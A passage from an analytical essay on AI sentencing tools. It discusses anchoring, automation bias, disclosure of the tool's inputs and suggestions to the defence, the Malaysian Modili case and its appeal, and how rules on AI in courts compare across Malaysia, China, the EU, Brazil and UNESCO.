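Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. The software could enforce this by hiding the suggestion until the judge has entered a provisional sentence. The suggestion could not influence that provisional sentence, and any later change would be visible. If the judge enters 16 months, sees a suggestion of 10 and imposes 15, anyone reviewing the case can see that the judge took one month off the provisional sentence and can ask why.

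The proposal follows from the anchoring experiments, but Wu and Lin report no test of it. A judge in a hurry could type in any number to unlock the suggestion. A judge who takes the step seriously may become attached to the first number and ignore a suggestion that exposes a real mistake. Drafting software could make this worse if the judge decides first and a language model then writes persuasive reasons for that decision. Researchers tested this way of working with real judges and found mixed evidence on whether it reinforced existing beliefs. Deciding first also achieves little in a Chinese guilty plea if the file already contains the prosecutor's recommendation with the software's number in it.

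Englich suggests that in ordinary trials the defence might do better to make its final case before the prosecutor does. In the experiments, defence lawyers moved their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without realising it. A court with a sentencing tool could likewise ask the defence to name a sentence before anyone runs the tool. Otherwise the defence lawyer, who is supposed to challenge the tool's suggestion, may be drawn towards it. This too is an inference from the experiments and has not been tested.

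Showing a range instead of a single figure is already common, but it may not remove anchoring. There is some indirect evidence from experiments on civil damages, reviewed by Englich, which found that an upper limit on awards can itself act as an anchor and push awards up. High caps on punitive damages also made awards more variable. A range of 8 to 12 months might therefore draw a judge who was thinking of 6 months up to 8, and one who was thinking of 9 towards 12. How much a range leaves to the judge also depends on its width. Little Judge Bao's range of 27 to 28 months is practically a single number, while a range of three to five years leaves most of the decision to the judge.

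A more cautious tool would show only similar cases and let the judge draw the conclusion. The judge could then read why one court gave 6 months and another 24. But every case comes with a sentence, and the cases at the top of the list may have the most influence, since the order and format of search results affect what people decide. Srinivasan also found that a murder case had a stronger effect on defendants who resembled the murderer, which is another reason for care because a similar-case tool selects for resemblance. The software could hide the past sentences until the judge has marked which cases are comparable. This would at least stop the judge from choosing cases that support a preferred number, but the design is untested.

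Courts can also require a sentence or two of reasons for both agreement and departure, so that agreeing takes as much work as departing. At present, a Chinese judge who stays inside the threshold doesn't have to write a justification. If reasons were required either way, the judge who wants 13 months would have less to gain from imposing 14. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which gives the idea some support, but the report doesn't cover sentencing reasons. Judges with dozens of cases a month would likely soon have a standard paragraph stating that the suggestion is appropriate in view of all the circumstances. A template would be harder to use if judges had to name a fact in the case that the tool did not take into account and explain why it does not change the sentence.

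Deviation warnings already require the judge to choose a sentence first, as these remedies try to do, because the software checks a draft. This holds at least if the platform hasn't displayed a prediction earlier. The danger comes from reporting the warning to the court's leadership. A court could send the warning to the judge alone, let the judge keep or change the sentence, and give the leadership only the overall pattern across many cases. An isolated bribe would then be harder to detect, so the court might still refer extreme deviations to someone with no say over the judge's promotion. It could also test the arrangement by assigning cases at random to private or reported warnings and comparing how often judges change their drafts. If they changed them much more often when the warnings were reported, the court would know that the argument in the warning had not persuaded them to make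 the extra changes.

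## Disclosure, reasons and appeal

If deviation warnings go only to the judge, the judge has less reason to conform, but nobody else can tell whether the judge took them seriously. Every private check has this drawback. A judge who notices that the software missed a confession can correct the list and sentence that defendant properly, but the next defendant's lawyer won't know to look for the same mistake. If the next judge overlooks it, an appeal court will see only that the sentence seems rather long.

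### What the parties and the appeal court need

In the Little Judge Bao example, a user who forgot to tick one mitigating factor got a suggestion of 40–42 months instead of 27–28. If the judge imposed 40 months and the court didn't disclose that it had used a tool, the defence could only argue that the sentence was too long, and an appeal court might well answer that the law allows three to ten years.

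A defence lawyer who knows that the judge used a tool can ask about it. The suggested sentence shows how close the judge's own sentence was to the tool's. To discover that a relevant factor was left unticked, the lawyer also needs to see the inputs and their labels. The lawyer can then point to the page in the case file that proves the factor. An appeal court can correct that mistake of fact without deciding how severely courts should punish the offence in general.

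The judge's reasons help show whether the mistake affected the sentence. It probably did if the judge wrote only that the suggested range was appropriate, but a judge who discussed the missing factor and still chose 40 months may have had the right facts in mind. The appeal court also needs to know which version of the tool the judge used.

Letting both parties see the list of inputs is useful even when every entry is true, because they can tell the judge what an entry leaves out. *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of rape cases, where the Malaysian tool has a field for whether the victim suffered psychological distress. The field accepts only "yes" or "no", so a victim who slept badly for a month and one who could not work for years get the same entry.

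Both sides need to see the tool's suggestion in time to respond to it. Sanghvi and colleagues report that in Malaysia the tool makes its suggestion after both sides have made their submissions. Neither side can then respond to it unless the magistrate lets them speak again. A few minutes for comments would be enough in most cases.

A defence lawyer who can run the tool can find out what changes the result, for example by entering a different occupation. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers in Shanghai had no access to the 206 System. In Peninsular Malaysia, a co-chair of the Bar Council's criminal law committee complained that lawyers had received no guidelines before the courts introduced the tool. The Taiwanese drunk-driving system is a better model in this respect because its developers also intended it for the public, so a lawyer could run the same query as the judge.

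#### Research or evidence?

A court might resist disclosure by comparing the tool to legal research, because judges don't normally give the parties a list of the precedents they looked up. David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, described the Malaysian tool in much this way in Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020), saying it saves time because the magistrate doesn't have to look up earlier cases during submissions.

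A tool's suggestion is only partly like a precedent. A judge who relies on a precedent usually cites it, and the defence can read it and argue that it is different. The defence can't do this with a suggestion based on hundreds of unnamed cases. The tool also uses facts about the defendant, such as age and employment, as a presentence report does. Even Eric Loomis, who never learned the COMPAS formula, could read and correct the answers that went into his score.

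The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice thinks that AI output could fall under the provisions in Malaysia's Evidence Act on documents produced by computers. If a suggested sentence counted as evidence, the defence could dispute its admissibility and weight, but there is no obvious procedure for challenging a suggestion that counts as research. The Malaysian cases that the Institute describes do not settle whether these suggestions are evidence or research.

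### *Public Prosecutor v Denis P. Modili*

Denis P. Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, was the first Malaysian defendant to challenge the tool. The prosecution charged him under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act with possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine in Penampang, Sabah, on 16 December 2019. He pleaded guilty. When he came before Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun in Kota Kinabalu on 19 February 2020, he was already serving an eight-month sentence for taking drugs, which had begun on 16 December.

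This case appeared earlier as *Denis v Public Prosecutor*, the name the Oxford Institute uses. Both names refer to the same entry in the law reports.

#### The objections

Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected before the magistrate used the tool, arguing that a court should consider only the material presented to it. He also raised the anchoring objection, even though the magistrate was free to ignore the tool's suggestion. The New Straits Times article *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) quotes him as saying, "I fear it might affect the court's thinking in sentencing."

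He also relied on two articles of the Federal Constitution. Article 5(1) forbids depriving anyone of life or personal liberty except in accordance with law, and Article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, many Malaysian lawyers object to the tool mainly because the Criminal Procedure Code has no framework for using AI. If the lawyers are right, a sentence based partly on a suggestion might not be "in accordance with law". The natural reply is that the law authorises the magistrate's sentence and the tool has no legal power of its own, but this reply is weaker the more the magistrate relies on the suggestion.

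Kakayun answered that the tool would help her decide, using data based on both sides' arguments. *Bread & Kaya 27* (Foong, 2021) summarises her published judgment, in which she held that the constitutional question was for a higher court to decide. She called the tool a mere guideline that the presiding officer may depart from.

In mitigation, Hamid stressed how little methamphetamine the police had found. He asked for less than five months, to run at the same time as the existing sentence.

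#### The suggestion and the sentence

The court entered details including Modili's age and employment into the tool. Daud (2022) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* that the tool recommended ten months in prison with a calculated probability of 54.31%. The court read this recommendation to Modili and explained the system to him before accepting his guilty plea a second time. Wong, who attended the hearing, told reporters that this allowed Modili to make an informed decision.

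Modili got more disclosure than most rules on court AI would have given him. He learned that the court was using a tool and that it suggested ten months, and he could still change his plea. After he confirmed the plea, the magistrate imposed twelve months. A defendant who hears a suggested sentence may take it as a forecast or even a promise, so the court has to make clear that the actual sentence can be higher.

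Nobody seems to have established what the 54.31% meant, though Khong and Ho considered what it might be. According to Foong, the tool recommends a fine or imprisonment and expresses its recommendations as percentages. If those were the only two options, a fine for Modili would have had 45.69%, nearly as much as imprisonment, and a defence lawyer could have used that to argue for a fine. If 54.31% was instead the probability of a term of exactly ten months, among dozens of possible terms, past sentences must have been very uniform, and the figure would have helped the prosecution.

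The magistrate gave deterrence as a reason for the extra two months, and Daud adds that she took account of the very high rate of drug cases in the area. These are ordinary reasons for a longer sentence, but the tool used sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, where earlier magistrates may also have added time to deter others. If they had, the suggested ten months already included some deterrence, and the extra two months counted it again. To avoid this, the magistrate would have needed a reason that the earlier sentences did not reflect, such as a rise in drug cases since 2019.

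#### The appeal

Modili filed a notice of appeal the next day. The High Court reduced his sentence from twelve months to six; the tool had suggested ten. The court gave no reason for the reduction and did not address the constitutional objections, which the magistrate had left to the higher courts. Wong had told reporters that only a court case could settle them.

The dates may explain this. Modili's eight-month term, counted from 16 December 2019, would have ended in mid-August 2020. Six months from the day of sentencing would have ended on about 19 August. Leaving aside any early release, the High Court's sentence therefore kept him in prison for only a few extra days, while the magistrate's would have added another six months. The High Court may have thought a few extra days were enough for 0.01 grams, but it may equally not have considered the dates.

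The lack of reasons mattered beyond Modili's case. A magistrate sentencing a similar defendant the following week could not tell whether to trust the tool less, give less weight to deterrence, or take more account of a sentence the defendant was already serving. The developers also could not tell whether the tool needed correction.

### What later courts reviewed

In *Public Prosecutor v Adrian Kheung Peng Yin* (2021), a Kuala Lumpur magistrate also went above the tool's suggestion, imposing a fine of 1,800 ringgit for voluntarily causing hurt when the tool had proposed 800 to 1,000.

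*Sukerdi bin Damit v Polis Diraja Malaysia* (2025) is more important for appeals, because the defendant argued that the suggested sentence itself was excessive. He had received the ten months that the tool recommended for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. The High Court in Sandakan, Sabah, dismissed the complaint, holding that the magistrate had applied the correct sentencing principles and considered all relevant factors.

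This approach is sensible up to a point, because an appeal court reviews the sentence, and a magistrate can reach the right sentence with a faulty tool. But when the sentence and the suggestion are identical, the court can't tell from the sentence alone whether the magistrate weighed the case or copied the suggestion. The passage the Oxford Institute quotes from the judgment is about the magistrate's reasoning, not the tool's inputs or comparisons.

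The drug cases with reported figures show why those inputs would have been worth seeing:

| Defendant | Methamphetamine | Suggested | Imposed | After appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modili (2020) | 0.01 g | 10 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| A 26-year-old man sentenced the same day (2020) | 0.16 g | 9 months | 9 months | No appeal reported |
| Sukerdi bin Damit (2025) | 0.07 g | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |

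The tool suggested a sentence one month shorter for the man with sixteen times as much methamphetamine as Modili. There may be a good reason, such as a difference in their criminal records, but the reason could also be Modili's age or employment, which would be much harder to defend. Hamid represented both men on the same day, and a printout of the inputs for each would have shown him where the two cases differed. He would also have needed to run the tool himself to find out which difference accounted for the extra month.

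Disclosure also makes small errors easier to appeal. Appeal courts generally change a sentence only if it is clearly too long or too short, or if the judge made a legal or factual mistake. If a wrong entry added a month to the tool's suggestion, the defendant has little chance of showing that the sentence is clearly excessive, but can show the mistake directly if the list of inputs was disclosed.

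### What the rules require

No Malaysian rule specific to AI required Kakayun to read the tool's suggested sentence to Modili. Other countries and international bodies have since adopted rules on AI in court, but these rarely entitle a defendant to see the tool's inputs.

| Rule | What it requires of the judge | Does the defence get the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's codes of judicial ethics | Independence and diligence, with nothing specific to AI | No specific right |
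| China's 2022 opinions | To treat AI results only as a reference | No specific right |
| EU AI Act | Little directly, because most duties fall on the supplier and the court | No specific right, but a right to an explanation |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | To supervise the AI and make the final decision | No specific right |
| UNESCO's guidelines | Nothing binding | No enforceable right |

#### Malaysia

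The Judges' Code of Ethics covers Malaysia's superior courts, and a similar code covers magistrates. The Oxford Institute suggests that the duty of independence could require judges to assess the case themselves, and that the duty of diligence could require them to check AI output before relying on it. This interpretation is reasonable, but a defendant would struggle to prove a breach without knowing what the judge had checked.

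Malaysia's AI Governance Bill might add more definite rules. The Business Times' *Malaysia plans first AI law in 2027 as scrutiny intensifies* reports that the digital minister told parliament in early October 2026 that the law was planned for early 2027. The government had not yet introduced the bill. On 24 November he was still explaining to parliament what it would do, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

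The most detailed account of the plans is the government's consultation paper of July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) summarises it and mentions no special rules for courts. Only personal use and national security are exempt, so court tools appear to be covered. A court that decides how to use a sentencing tool would seem to be a "deployer", the term for anyone who puts an AI system into use. Deployers would have to give "due regard" to five principles, including explainability and a ban on placing important decisions entirely beyond human review. A sentencing tool that leaves the decision to a magistrate would easily comply with that ban.

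The stricter duties, such as risk assessment, documentation and human oversight, would apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it could cause death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of liberty, or a breach of written law. A sentencing tool might not qualify. If a tool suggests ten months where six would be right, and the magistrate imposes ten, the defendant loses four months of liberty. But the law allows a ten-month sentence, so the loss may not be "unlawful". Parliament could remove the doubt by listing sentencing tools as high-risk.

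The same problem affects incident reports. The proposed definition of an incident covers weaknesses, unexpected effects and possibly near misses as well as breakdowns, but the event must still involve one of the four harms. A tool that adds a month to the sentence it suggests for every foreign defendant might breach the constitutional guarantee of equality, but a court would have to decide that first. The proposals Baker McKenzie summarises also give individuals no right to an explanation.

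#### China

The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions forbid AI to replace the judge and allow its results to serve only as a reference. Users may decline help from AI or stop using it at any time. But a judge whose draft triggers a deviation warning has little choice in practice, because the judge has to answer the warning. The same opinions encourage courts to use deviation warnings in managing their work.

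The opinions also contain a transparency principle, under which courts should make sure that the responsible bodies can review and test how a system collects data and reaches its conclusions. Suppliers should explain a product's functions, performance and limits in understandable terms when courts start using it. The principle helps auditors examine the data and logic as well as the result, but it does not expressly give defendants a right to know that a judge used a tool or to see the labels on their own case.

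Separate guidance from 2020 on searching for similar cases comes closer to requiring courts to give reasons. If the prosecution or defence relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official guiding cases, the judgment must state whether the court follows it and why. If they rely on another similar case, the court may respond less formally. Neither duty arises for a case that software shows only to the judge, because the parties can't rely on a case they don't know about. Disclosure would let them rely on such cases under a procedure that Chinese courts already have.

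#### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) shows how a detailed statute deals with these tools, although it does not apply to courts in Malaysia, China or Taiwan. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. This includes tools that suggest sentences, because they help judges apply the law to the facts of a case.

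Article 6 exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions. One exemption covers software that detects deviations from earlier decisions, as long as it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The supplier of a deviation-warning platform would probably try to claim this exemption. A program that examines last year's judgments for unusual patterns could well qualify, but a platform that holds up a judge's draft until the judge justifies it should not, because it is meant to influence a decision the judge has not finished making. The exemption is also unavailable for systems that profile people, and a tool that uses a defendant's job and marital status arguably does that.

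The Act deals with crime prediction separately. Article 5 prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Tools with a broader basis that help the police assess the risk of offending are legal but have their own entry in the list of high-risk systems. The ban does not cover a tool that suggests sentences from proved sentencing factors.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the court to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These provisions make supervision possible, but they do not require judges to reread the file, check a label or record what they checked.

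Article 26 also requires the court to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The court must make sure that the inputs it controls are relevant and representative, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Appeals can take longer than that, so a court that deletes its logs after six months might destroy records the defendant needs. The Act does not expressly give the defendant a right to a copy of the inputs.

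Defendants can have a right to an explanation under Article 86. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a sentence, this should at least include the suggestion and whether the judge followed it. It might also include the factors that mattered most, but "main elements" is vague enough that a court could leave out a minor factor that was labelled incorrectly.

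The right under Article 86 applies only if the decision is based on the tool's output. A judge could say, as the trial judge did in *Loomis*, that the sentence would have been the same without the tool, and conclude that the article does not apply. The better interpretation would cover any case in which the judge saw a suggestion before choosing the sentence, because judges can't reliably tell whether a number influenced them.

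European defendants will have to wait for most of this. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for court tools is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether a defendant could use it earlier.

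#### Brazil and UNESCO

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Like the EU Act, the resolution distinguishes between predicting crime and applying the law. It forbids courts to base decisions on AI that predicts crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. Courts may use AI that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts, but the resolution classes it as high-risk and requires courts to audit and monitor it. Software that detects deviations from earlier decisions is generally low-risk if it does not replace human assessment.

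The resolution requires courts to tell outside users clearly when a service uses AI and that its proposals are not binding. But a judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision can choose whether to mention it in the text. The court's internal system must record the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. An auditor could therefore discover that AI helped write a judgment whose text doesn't mention it. If the AI draft included a suggested sentence, as in the system Taiwan suspended, the defendant would need to know that before the deadline for an appeal.

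UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) recommend principles including transparency, explainability, auditability and human oversight. They bind judges only if a country's own rules adopt them, and Malaysia had not done so by July 2026. A defence lawyer asking a court to disclose the tool's inputs could still cite them as an international standard. A court that agreed with the principles would still have to decide whether explainability means a general description of the tool or the labels in this defendant's case.

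### Would disclosure slow the courts or help people game the tool?

Courts adopt sentencing tools partly to save time, but judges may lose much of that time if they have to print the inputs, invite comments and explain their response to the tool's suggestion. Taiwanese criminal judges each had about 60 new cases a month in 2022. If a printout took five minutes of court time in each case, that would be five hours a month. If one case in ten led to half an hour of argument, that would add three hours, for a total of about one working day.

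That takes substantial time, but courts would have to spend some of it anyway. If the parties disagree about whether the defendant surrendered, for example, the court has to resolve this, and it is quicker to do so before sentencing than on appeal. Courts could also limit full written reasons to cases where a party objects to an input or the judge departs from the suggestion. A short standard statement would do for the rest, although this would again make it easier to agree with the suggestion than to depart from it.

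Malaysia's judiciary has argued that disclosure saves time. Wong hoped to extend the tool to compensation for injuries in car accidents. He said both lawyers would then know the likely award and could settle before trial, leaving the court free to hear genuine disputes. Settling this way requires that the lawyers can see the tool's suggestion. The same reasoning applies to sentencing, at least when both sides accept the facts.

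One objection to disclosing what a tool counts is that people will adjust their cases to suit it. A defendant might pay compensation just before the hearing to get a shorter sentence, but the guidelines encourage this. A defendant might also produce a letter from a friendly employer. The letter may be false, and the court should check it, as it would without software. If a genuine letter about a new job takes two months off a sentence for no good legal reason, the tool gives it too much weight, and keeping that weight secret would only prevent people from noticing.

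Secrecy also doesn't stop a prosecutor with access from gaming the tool. The prosecutor could enter a case in several ways and choose the description that produces the sentence they want. The defence, without access, could not do the same or discover that it had happened. Giving both sides access and recording every run would make this much harder.

The objection is stronger against publishing the full model. Someone who had it could search for the combination of claims that produces the shortest sentence, including claims that are hard to disprove. But a defendant doesn't need the full model to correct a wrong label. A court could give the parties the inputs, labels and suggestion in every case, and show the full model only to an auditor or an expert bound by confidentiality. This would also address much of the developers' concern about trade secrets, though the defence would have to rely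 on someone else to examine the weights.

Disclosure can also discourage judges from departing from the tool's suggestion, a drawback that its supporters discuss less. Once a suggestion is public, newspapers can compare it with the sentence, as they did in Modili's case on the first day. A magistrate may seem harsh for going above the suggestion or soft on crime for going below it, so judges who want to avoid criticism have another reason to stay close to it. A court could reduce this pressure by giving the suggestion to the parties and the appeal court but leaving it out of the published judgment, and releasing combined figures on departures once a year. The public would then learn less about individual cases, and researchers would find it harder to check whether the tool had influenced a sentence.
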